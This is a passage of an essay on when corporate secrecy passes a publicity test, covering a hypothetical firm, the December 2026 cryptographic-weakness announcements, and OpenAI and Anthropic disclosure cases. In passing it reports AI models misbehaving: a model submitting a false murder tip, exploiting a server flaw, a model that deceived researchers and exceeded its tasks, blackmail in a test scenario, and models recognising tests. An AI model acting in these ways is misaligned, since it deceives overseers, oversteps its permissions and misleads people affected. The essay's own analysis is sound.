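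Honest mistakes can also outnumber correct judgements if the exception is rare. Suppose a notice would be dangerous in one case out of fifty, and Dunmore always recognises such a case but also wrongly sees danger in a tenth of the other forty-nine. It will want to stay silent in about six cases out of fifty, and will be right in only one of them. If silence also requires the agreement of a reviewer who makes mistakes at the same rate, but independently of Dunmore, decisions to stay silent will be right about two times in three. A reviewer who shares the company's assumptions would help much less.

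A sincere company should also weigh the harm its silence might do. People who object to how their colleagues are using a shallow secret can discuss their objections with many others without revealing its content. Pozen thinks the keepers of a deep secret may have nobody to turn to except the press. He suggests that this explains why Thomas Tamm, a lawyer at the Justice Department, called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's secret surveillance program. A tester at Dunmore with nobody to consult might give a reporter the whole file, including the method of attack. Bostrom takes the dangers of information very seriously, but he also warns that restrictions on it have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

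Dunmore should therefore treat its belief as a reason to get a second opinion quickly. It could show the cybersecurity office the result and a draft of the safest notice it can write. If the office agrees that even this notice would help attackers, Dunmore can stay silent under its published rule while the utilities make repairs. If the office disagrees, Dunmore should publish the notice, even though its insiders still think that would be a mistake.

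The case is hardest when Dunmore has no published rule and no time to consult anyone, perhaps because attackers are already testing controllers and would recognise any announcement as a clue. A few days of silence might then be the best option. The town could later conclude, as Mokrosinska allows for governments, that it had no reason to regret what Dunmore did. But the emergency wouldn't excuse releasing the model in the meantime, because Dunmore can avoid adding to the danger by waiting.

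## The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Attackers could use these weaknesses, so in the months before December 2026 each company had to decide what to say about them. Both told the US government. The public did not learn of them until December 2, when the government announced the discoveries without naming the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that the discoveries were theirs.

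Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without having communicated before, and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. The most common kinds are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different hard problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, but none exists yet. NIST, the US agency that sets civilian cryptographic standards, has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and many organisations had plans to switch.

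### A week of announcements

On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published research on a different problem, describing a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which rest on lattice mathematics. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. People were already nervous because of rumours that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem with large implications for encryption.

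On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and described these, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office said that recent advances in AI did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* names eight companies that backed the faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI were among them, but they signed as supporters and had not yet confirmed that the warning concerned their own work.

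Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on Thursday that the discovery was new and valid. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. That evening NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans but named no algorithms. The Financial Times had meanwhile reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were behind the discoveries. The two companies confirmed this on Saturday, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

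### What the companies said and left out

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They said that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Both had planned to finish their own switch to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

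The companies openly withheld their methods and exact timelines, but they also left out the names of the affected algorithms without mentioning the omission. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the discoveries only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely. The companies also did not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, or whether they had both found the same weakness.

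Any expert will notice that the algorithms are missing, so the omission hides very little. But the companies never acknowledged the omission and therefore never had to defend it. The table compares their statement with the parts of a notice that Dunmore would need.

| Part of a notice | What Anthropic and OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| A definite admission of withholding | Yes for methods and exact timelines, no for the algorithms |
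| The kind of thing withheld | Mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |
| How serious it is | No immediate threat, with no scale |
| A reason for each item | None stated directly |
| A standing rule | None |
| Who has read the full result | They reported to the US government, but name no office or outside reviewer |
| A date for reviewing the decision | None |

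Readers can easily think of a safety reason for withholding the methods, but withholding the timelines is harder to explain. A foreign laboratory might infer from an exact discovery date which generation of model made the discovery, and so how capable its own model would have to be. The date would also reveal how long the companies and the government had kept quiet, which they may not have wanted to discuss. The companies could have avoided this question about motive by giving the number of days between each discovery and the report to the government, without giving either date.

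The companies said they did the research because testing models before release shows what they can do, and finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They added that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries, which CyberScoop reads as a reply to people who want to restrict such work. These are reasonable arguments for the research, but they don't justify the secrecy, which is the main concern of Thompson's requirement.

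### What outsiders could do and what they couldn't check

The announcements gave organisations a reason to hurry, and the NSA told them to list everywhere they use vulnerable cryptography, prioritise hardware and built-in software that they might be unable to update later, and require post-quantum methods in new purchases. They can do this without knowing which algorithm is weak, because the replacement is the same whichever it is. Hurst (2026) makes this point in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* while discussing the NSA's wording, which he thinks can't establish what the companies found.

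The name of the algorithm matters more when an organisation is deciding what to replace first. A bank can't replace everything at once. If only the smaller elliptic curves were weak, it could temporarily move those systems to a larger curve or to RSA. Without the name, it might spend the first few months on systems that were never at much risk. People who own bitcoin have a similar problem, because its signatures depend on elliptic curves. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies didn't say whether elliptic curves were affected.

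The companies' schedule is some evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. They are unlikely to have compressed several years of work into about seven months because of a purely academic result, and they wouldn't accept a deadline of next June if they expected attacks in January. Outsiders can check part of this schedule, because anyone who connects to a company's server can see which method it uses to agree on a key.

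They can't check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly or whether the threat is as limited as the companies and the government say. The three agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", and the companies consulted the government about what to disclose, so the government's and the companies' assurances are not independent of each other. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, added some support when he told journalists that the discovery was valid and posed no immediate threat, but he wouldn't say whether it involved quantum computers.

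An academic cryptographer who had read the findings could have said whether the public description was fair. But academic cryptographers have mostly kept quiet, and Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they spoke publicly, they could also lose access to further information about one of the biggest events in their field. To check the word "promptly", Anthropic could have asked one of the METR staff with employee-like access to read the test logs and confirm the dates. A published hash wouldn't confirm them, because it can't show how long before the hash's publication the discovery was made.

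### The costs of partial disclosure

Wednesday's official notices seemed to conflict, with one describing a "significant threat" and the other reporting no "immediate and widespread threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief. They are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, especially to military equipment that stays in use for decades. But readers who didn't know what the companies had found couldn't tell whether the agencies were describing the same assessment or disagreeing.

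The lattice papers made this worse. On the same Wednesday, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that British organisations should keep to their existing timelines. The NCSC was talking about the lattice papers and the NSA about the secret discoveries, but the NSA hadn't made clear that these were different. Whitehouse made the distinction on Thursday, and the companies did so on Saturday.

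Specialists tried to work out which encryption methods were affected. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several, some of them widely used on websites. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He maintains a respected cryptographic library, so people took his view seriously. Hurst was less confident, because the NSA already preferred a larger curve and long RSA keys in its older guidance, so the new list might have looked the same without any discovery. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one widely used curve, P-256, was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

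In *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, orthonormal (2026) took the notice as strong evidence that AI had shown that factoring or elliptic-curve problems can be solved efficiently, at least in theory. A commenter wondered whether an intelligence agency was instead about to have a working quantum computer.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed. In posts that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he called the matter "a big deal" and told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found "not very clear".

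If Valsorda is right, leaving the algorithm's name out of the NSA's advisory did little good, because any skilled attacker could have inferred it the day the advisory appeared, while ordinary operators still had to guess. If he is wrong, the omission did some harm, because some people are now replacing the wrong systems first.

Caputo and colleagues reported that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week and that cybersecurity shares rose. On Saturday bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. It is hard to say how much of the week's fall to count as harm. If bitcoin's signatures are weaker than people thought, its owners needed to know and the price should have fallen. Otherwise, people sold because of a danger that one more sentence in the announcement could have ruled out.

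Soghoian worries more about a rushed switch. He compares it to the repairs organisations made before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes cost more and can shut down important systems. The government was asking organisations to hurry, so any effective warning would have carried some of this risk, but an organisation that knows where the danger is can at least focus its rushed work there.

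### Whether a different notice would have done better

The government could have said nothing about the discoveries. It already had a public reason for urging a faster switch, since the president had signed an order in June to prepare for attacks by quantum computers. Giving only that reason would have avoided a week of alarm, but it would have been a cover story. It probably wouldn't have lasted long, because many people at companies and agencies in two countries already knew about the discoveries.

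It might not have worked even while it lasted. Organisations had heard about quantum computers for years and were in no great hurry to replace their cryptography. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years later, until they learned of the new weaknesses. An effort to get everyone to replace their cryptography succeeds only if people know why they should take part, which is close to what Kant had in mind in his affirmative formula.

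Publishing the methods would have been much worse than what happened, because nobody could have finished switching algorithms before attackers used them. It is less clear whether the companies should have named the algorithms. Dunmore's attacker had forty brands of controller to search, but there are only a few main kinds of public-key cryptography. If an attacker thought three were equally likely to be weak, he would have to study two on average to find the weak one, so knowing its name would halve his work. The government had already told him that there was something to find, which helped him more than the name would have.

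Still, half of a long research project could take several months, and many organisations will need longer than that to switch. The companies therefore had a plausible hazard reason for leaving out the names. They should have stated that reason and a date for reconsidering the decision, such as the end of their own switch in 2027.

A simpler improvement would have been to publish Saturday's statement on Wednesday. It would have told people that the lattice papers were unrelated and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Neither fact is much use to an attacker, and sharing them earlier could have prevented much of the confusion without revealing anything more about the mathematics. Caputo and colleagues describe Saturday's announcements as an attempt to avoid repeating a "chaotic rollout".

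### The weeks before December 2

Until December 2, the discoveries were a deep secret from the public, although the government knew. The companies do fairly well by Pozen's rules of thumb for such secrets. Disclosure could have done severe harm, and few people would dispute the aim of protecting the internet's cryptography. The companies also told the government, which had far more authority than they did. Unlike Dunmore, they weren't about to sell the models that had made the discoveries, or at least hadn't announced a plan to.

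The companies and the government might have needed to stay silent for several weeks, but it is difficult to see why they would have needed many months. When someone finds a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately so that the maker can repair it before attackers hear of it. Nobody can repair a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, and most of them won't know to hurry until someone tells them. The companies and the government could use a quiet period to check the findings, because a false alarm would have been expensive, and to write guidance and warn the operators of the most sensitive systems.

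Waiting also had a drawback. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A lawyer or hospital that had known of the danger in the autumn could have protected new messages sooner. Switching later does not protect messages that someone has already copied.

The companies' phrase "in recent months" doesn't show how long they waited. The missing dates matter more for assessing their conduct than the missing methods, which would mostly be of mathematical interest. The dates would show whether the government and the companies spent the time on necessary work.

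Anthropic's decision to publish the lattice papers on November 30 looks worse in this light. It almost certainly knew about the other weaknesses by then, because the government announced them two days later. Someone who read only the papers would have had new reason to doubt the replacements, but not the cryptography already in use. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice partly because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. An organisation with the same hesitation might have delayed its transition just as it became more urgent. Anthropic could have held the papers for two days and published them alongside the warning.

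### Consulting the government

Asking the government for advice was sensible. Officials can warn military networks and allies, and they know things about foreign intelligence services that an AI company doesn't. Voters can also hold a government responsible for a bad decision if they know about it.

But the government had its own interest in the advice it gave, because the NSA's work includes reading other countries' communications, and a weakness that few people know about can help it do that. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them secret for that purpose. He says only people with access to classified information could answer, and he presents no evidence that it had. He also describes the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws as biased towards secrecy, and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics behind cryptography.

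The administration also had reasons to do with how people would react. It wanted to calm them, and one official told Axios that bank accounts weren't being drained and nobody needed to hoard food. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that cooperation with the companies was essential to American commercial leadership as well as national security. Trying to calm people was reasonable if the threat was limited, but it also gave officials a motive to choose more reassuring wording, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

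"Close consultation" could mean officials gave advice, or that the companies would publish nothing without official approval. The companies said they had also emphasised the need to move "responsibly and quickly", which may mean they pressed for an earlier announcement. If the government insisted on a delay, voters should be able to question it about that decision. If the companies made the decision themselves, consulting officials doesn't give them a government's authority to keep secrets.

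By the end of the week, nobody had publicly agreed to explain the secrecy. Whitehouse said that questions about why the details weren't public were "for NSA". The NSA had given no reason in its notices, and the companies said only that they had consulted the government. This falls short of what Thompson requires, because people knew about the secret but nobody would defend it to them. The companies could still say who decided what to withhold, and promise that once enough systems have switched, they will publish the dates of the discoveries and of their reports to the government.

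## Which corporate secrets the test rules out and which it allows

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI at least admitted that they were keeping their methods secret. Six earlier decisions by the two companies range from much less open than that to somewhat more open. OpenAI made five of them, so they illustrate kinds of secrecy but don't show how common each kind is among AI companies. Companies seldom publish their rule for withholding a particular piece of information, so outsiders have to infer it from what the company did and how it explained the decision.

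### Leavers who couldn't say what they had signed

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote in May 2024 that the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. She added, "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." According to Futurism, employees had to sign it to keep their equity.

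Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested (already earned) equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He said the clause about cancelling equity should never have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known what was happening. He answered the complaint about equity but didn't explain why departing employees couldn't say that they had signed.

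OpenAI could protect its trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality clause, which people can admit to having signed. The rule that best explains why it wanted the non-disparagement agreements kept secret is "We have departing employees promise not to criticise us, and to hide the promise, so that people take their silence as a good sign."

This kind of silence can mislead outsiders. If ten people leave with serious safety worries and each has an even chance of speaking out, the chance that all ten stay quiet is about one in a thousand. An outsider who hears nothing and doesn't know about the agreements will reasonably conclude that few of the leavers were worried.

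Once people know the rule, they no longer find the silence reassuring, and job applicants can ask for different terms before they join. Both reactions are justified, so the rule fails Kant's test even with Luban's repair. Piper's story then gave the rule the publicity that Kant's test treats as hypothetical. Afterward, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", as quoted by a commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

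The rule fails Rawls's condition too. According to the post, most people, including many OpenAI employees, hadn't realised that the company was silencing those who left. Departing employees knew their own terms but couldn't compare them with anyone else's. OpenAI couldn't have met Thompson's requirement either, because defending the arrangement in public would have revealed it.

The secrecy still caused trouble after OpenAI gave up the agreements, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a quiet former employee was still bound or had nothing to say. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released most people and that the great majority of them hadn't commented in public. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* borrows a remedy from companies that might receive secret warrants for their customers' data. Such a company states publicly that it has received none and removes the statement if one arrives,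 so it never has to mention the warrant. A former employee could likewise state that nothing prevents her from criticising OpenAI. This works only if most people who are free to speak say so, since otherwise a missing statement means very little.

### A breach that only insiders heard about

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times story, reports that he took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023, and the public learned of it from the Times in July 2024.

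According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, OpenAI said a public announcement was unnecessary because the hacker had taken no user or partner data. The company also didn't consider the breach a threat to national security. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI didn't tell the FBI and that nobody thought the hacker had links to a foreign government.

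The rule seems to have been "We announce a breach only if someone has taken customers' or partners' data." OpenAI could have published this in advance. Hackers would have gained nothing from it, and customers would have known which breaches they would be told about. Lawmakers might have objected that the theft of AI designs matters too, but if the rule's purpose was to spare people news they couldn't use, their objection wouldn't have defeated that purpose. If the purpose was to keep lawmakers from taking an interest in OpenAI's security, the rule would fail the test for the same reason as Dunmore's rule about regulation. Nothing OpenAI has said shows that it had this second purpose.

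OpenAI's silence about the hack passes Kant's test on the charitable reading, but it fails any requirement of actual notice. For fifteen months nobody outside OpenAI could question its view that the hacker had no foreign links, although the FBI was much better placed to judge that. By Pozen's measure, telling one FBI agent would have done more to make the secret shallow than telling the whole staff.

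One insider, the programme manager Leopold Aschenbrenner, disagreed and wrote to the board that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, but told the Times that his concerns hadn't led to his departure. His memo shows that a reasonable person with the facts could doubt the company's judgement. Outsiders couldn't have taken either side without knowing about the breach.

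OpenAI may have had a security reason to keep quiet for a few weeks, since another hacker could have tried the same route before the company closed it. By the summer of 2023, OpenAI could have announced that an intruder had read internal discussions of its technology but hadn't reached customer data or the models. That announcement probably wouldn't have helped a rival or a thief.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

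On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

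Anthropic found the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published a report on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days before the police heard from Anthropic, 72 passed before the company knew there was anything to report. It withheld information from the police only for the last nine days, and from the public for two more. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) notes that when Anthropic notified the police, it told them it would publish a report that Friday.

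No one can fail a publicity test for hiding something they don't know, but the test can still apply to a company's rule for supervising its models. If a company announced "We let our models act on live websites and check later what they did", cities would have good reason to ask how much later, and to block the models until they got an answer. So the police have a serious complaint about the 72 days, but it is mainly about supervision.

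The nine-day delay is easier to judge as secrecy. A company could openly say that it takes time to check incidents before reporting them, as in Dunmore's five-day rule, if nobody needs to act in the meantime. The police might have needed to, since a detective could have spent the week looking for a witness who didn't exist. Luckily, the tip had gone to spam and nobody had forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic should still have told the police within a day or so, even if a public report needed longer.

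Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of incident, including models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says it left out the names of the organisations involved because they had asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that it therefore gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

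This comes close to a proper notice. Readers learn what is missing and why, and the organisations can dispute the account because they know what happened to them. Hazard is a better reason for anonymity in the case of the server with the software flaw than in the case of the police website, which has a form meant for strangers to fill in. For the police, the more relevant reason is that the organisations asked for anonymity, but such a request isn't always a good reason. A public agency might make one to avoid embarrassment in front of its own citizens. The Philadelphia police did speak publicly about the incident, which they could do only because Anthropic had told them about it.

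### A model that OpenAI decided not to sell

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Journal's account, as summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

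The rule "We don't release a model that falls short of our safety standards" passes Kant's test easily. Publicizing the rule even helps, because customers who know about it have more reason to trust the models that OpenAI does release. Cancelling the launch also removed most of the danger to the public, so the public has much less claim to know the details.

But the results could matter to people outside OpenAI. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to improve on it, particularly at working without human help. Anyone who used the older model would want to know whether it had the same faults in a milder form. They can't tell from OpenAI's phrase about the bar, which also leaves out how far the new model fell short. In a better notice, OpenAI would have said whether the results changed its view of the model it was already selling.

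It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have said anything if the Journal hadn't published its story. A confirmation gives readers much the same information as a notice, but if a company only confirms what reporters find out, reporters decide which subjects it discloses. If nobody at the Journal had heard about GPT-6.1 Astra, the public might never have known that there were test results to ask about.

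Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mentioned an unreleased "Model 2" but didn't explain why it was unreleased. According to thezvi, the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the better of two earlier models. In the same commentary, thezvi guesses that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to sell, or likely to speed up other developers. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the public a reason but no measurement.

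### GPT-4 and GPT-2

In its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI disclosed unprompted that it was leaving out details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it didn't say who they would be.

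OpenAI could publish a rule of withholding designs to stop rivals from copying them, since it had just done so. Rivals would have liked the details, but knowing that OpenAI was withholding them didn't help rivals get around the secrecy. Researchers had a better objection, because it is harder to judge a model's risks without knowing what data it was trained on. They could at least object openly, and many did.

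The notice's weakness is that it gave competition and safety as reasons without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. His answer was more informative than the report because it implied that the commercial reason was the main one, so readers shouldn't assume that OpenAI would publish the design if someone showed that it was harmless. The report could have ranked the two reasons in one sentence, and his clarification would then have been unnecessary.

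OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text-writing model, is the clearest example of corporate secrecy that passes the test. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it said it wouldn't release the full version yet because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or produce spam. It released a version about a twelfth the size, along with a paper describing the work. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, called it an experiment, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

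OpenAI was mostly withholding a product here, and much less risk information than in the other cases, but its decision had the structure Thompson asks for. People knew what OpenAI was holding back, why, and when it would reconsider. Some researchers objected that the danger was exaggerated and that withholding the model would hinder research. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own version of the full model, which was strong evidence that secrecy could only delay its spread. None of this required OpenAI to reveal anything dangerous, and it meant that the company made its final decision in front of people who had already criticised the first one.

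### What separates the cases

The table compares the three versions of publicity. The middle column shows only whether outsiders knew the rule when the company applied it, which is one part of Rawls's condition.

| Case | Could the rule survive publicity? | Did outsiders know the rule? | Did the company announce and defend the secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | No | No | No |
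| OpenAI's 2023 breach | Yes, on a charitable reading | No | No |
| Anthropic's false tip, once discovered | Yes | Partly | Yes, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Partly | Partly, after a newspaper report |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with two reasons run together |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hiding an arrangement so that people will misread what they see always fails the test. The hidden exit agreements led people to misread former employees' silence, and a safety report that omits the one bad result leads readers to misread the good ones. Hiding the existence of a secret isn't enough to fail, because an agency that gives a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, does that too, under a public rule.

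A company that withholds information under an acceptable rule it never announced fails the test only if the test requires actual notice of the rule. OpenAI's silence about its 2023 breach is such a case, and disputes about corporate secrecy will probably often concern similar ones. A company can nearly always find an acceptable rule that fits what it did. OpenAI's explanation became public fifteen months after the breach, when nobody outside the company could check whether it was the reason OpenAI had acted on at the time. This is a strong argument for requiring actual notice.

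In the cases that pass, such as Dunmore's draft notice, the company admits it is keeping a secret and gives a reason that someone could dispute. The false tip also shows that the people directly affected may need to hear much sooner than everyone else, and a company can usually tell them privately without danger.

### Open secrecy that is still wrong

If OpenAI had published its exit agreements and let people say that they had signed, recruits would have known the terms, and outsiders would have known not to infer anything from a former employee's silence. If the agreements' ban on criticism was meant only to limit bad press, it might well pass the publicity test, because it would still stop the people who had signed from criticising the company. But it would also stop an employee who had seen a serious danger from warning anyone, which seems wrong even if OpenAI was open about the ban.

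Kant's remark about superior power implied that a policy can be public and still unjust. The cases also raise the practical worry that a company may treat its own announcement as permission. After publishing the agreements, OpenAI could have told a critic that everybody knew the terms and people had freely chosen to join. A resident of Dunmore's town might hear something similar after an attack.

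The best reply is that a notice is only meant to let people challenge the decision. It doesn't count as consent, and the stated reason still has to be good enough. Critics could challenge the decisions on GPT-4 and GPT-2 while those decisions still mattered, but almost nobody could challenge the exit agreements until a reporter saw one. The reply is weaker when critics have no power to change anything. Researchers complained about the GPT-4 report, and OpenAI kept the details secret anyway. In such cases a notice may be most useful to legislators, who can learn from it which practices they need to forbid.

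### Notices that tell readers nothing

A company can also technically give notice with a stock phrase. "We have withheld some details for safety reasons" discloses the withholding and gives a reason, but readers can't tell what the danger is or what would have to change before the company could publish them. The GPT-4 report's phrase about "safety implications" had this fault because it didn't link any of the missing details to a particular danger.

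Anthropic gave a much more specific reason in October 2025, in its safety document for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic says it chose not to report full results from three families of test scenarios, in which a model might blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic doubted that the results showed how the model would behave in a real situation.

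This is neither a hazard reason nor a commercial one, and readers can dispute it. They might argue that Anthropic should have published the results with a warning or built scenarios the model wouldn't recognise. They also learn that the model could often tell when it was being tested, which affects how far they should trust its other results.

The difference suggests checking whether the company could have given the same reason for almost any other omission. "For safety reasons" could explain leaving out a virus sequence or a page about staff turnover, while Anthropic's sentence about recognised tests would fit few other omissions. If a company has to be vague to protect the secret, it can give the specific reason to a reviewer and say publicly that it has done so.

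Disclosing that something was withheld is better than silence, even if the reason given is vague, because readers can count the omissions. If a developer cites "safety" for thirty omissions over three years and never fills in any of them, people have grounds to stop believing that reason. Readers can't keep such a record when a developer leaves things out silently. But legislators may see "safety" cited in every report and conclude that they have solved the problem, so a law that requires a reason should also let someone reject one as too vague.

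### Danger as advertising

A notice of danger can attract customers. A company that says its model is too powerful to release is also claiming that the model is powerful, and some of GPT-2's critics accused OpenAI of seeking attention in this way. Secrecy makes such a claim hard to disprove, because outsiders can't test a model or an attack that the company won't show them. The December 2026 announcement would be open to the same suspicion if the British and American governments hadn't confirmed the threat.

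Publicity about danger can also hurt the company. In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page safety report on Claude Opus 4, which described how the model turned to blackmail in a fictional scenario where it was about to be replaced. Fortune (2025) reported that headlines "blared" about scheming and deception, and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Such a report may convince an investor that the product is impressive but lead a parent to keep it out of the house. A company therefore can't be sure beforehand that a frightening notice will benefit it.

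Outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up when it issues a danger notice. Suppose the attention from a notice is worth $20 million to Dunmore, and each week of launch delay costs it $8 million. If the danger is invented, Dunmore won't add a three-week delay, because it would lose $24 million to gain $20 million. If the danger is real, and Dunmore expects an early launch to cost it $50 million on average in lawsuits and lost customers, the delay is worth it. So a company that announces a grave danger and launches on schedule deserves more suspicion than one that waits.

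This sign can mislead too. A company whose product is late for other reasons loses nothing by calling the delay caution, and a company with a real danger may have fixed it in time. A reviewer who has read the result can deal with both cases, so reviewers should check claims of danger as carefully as claims of safety. Until someone has checked, it is sensible to act on a warning that may be an advertisement if doing so takes little money or effort. The town's engineers can inspect their pumps without deciding whether Dunmore is also trying to impress its investors.
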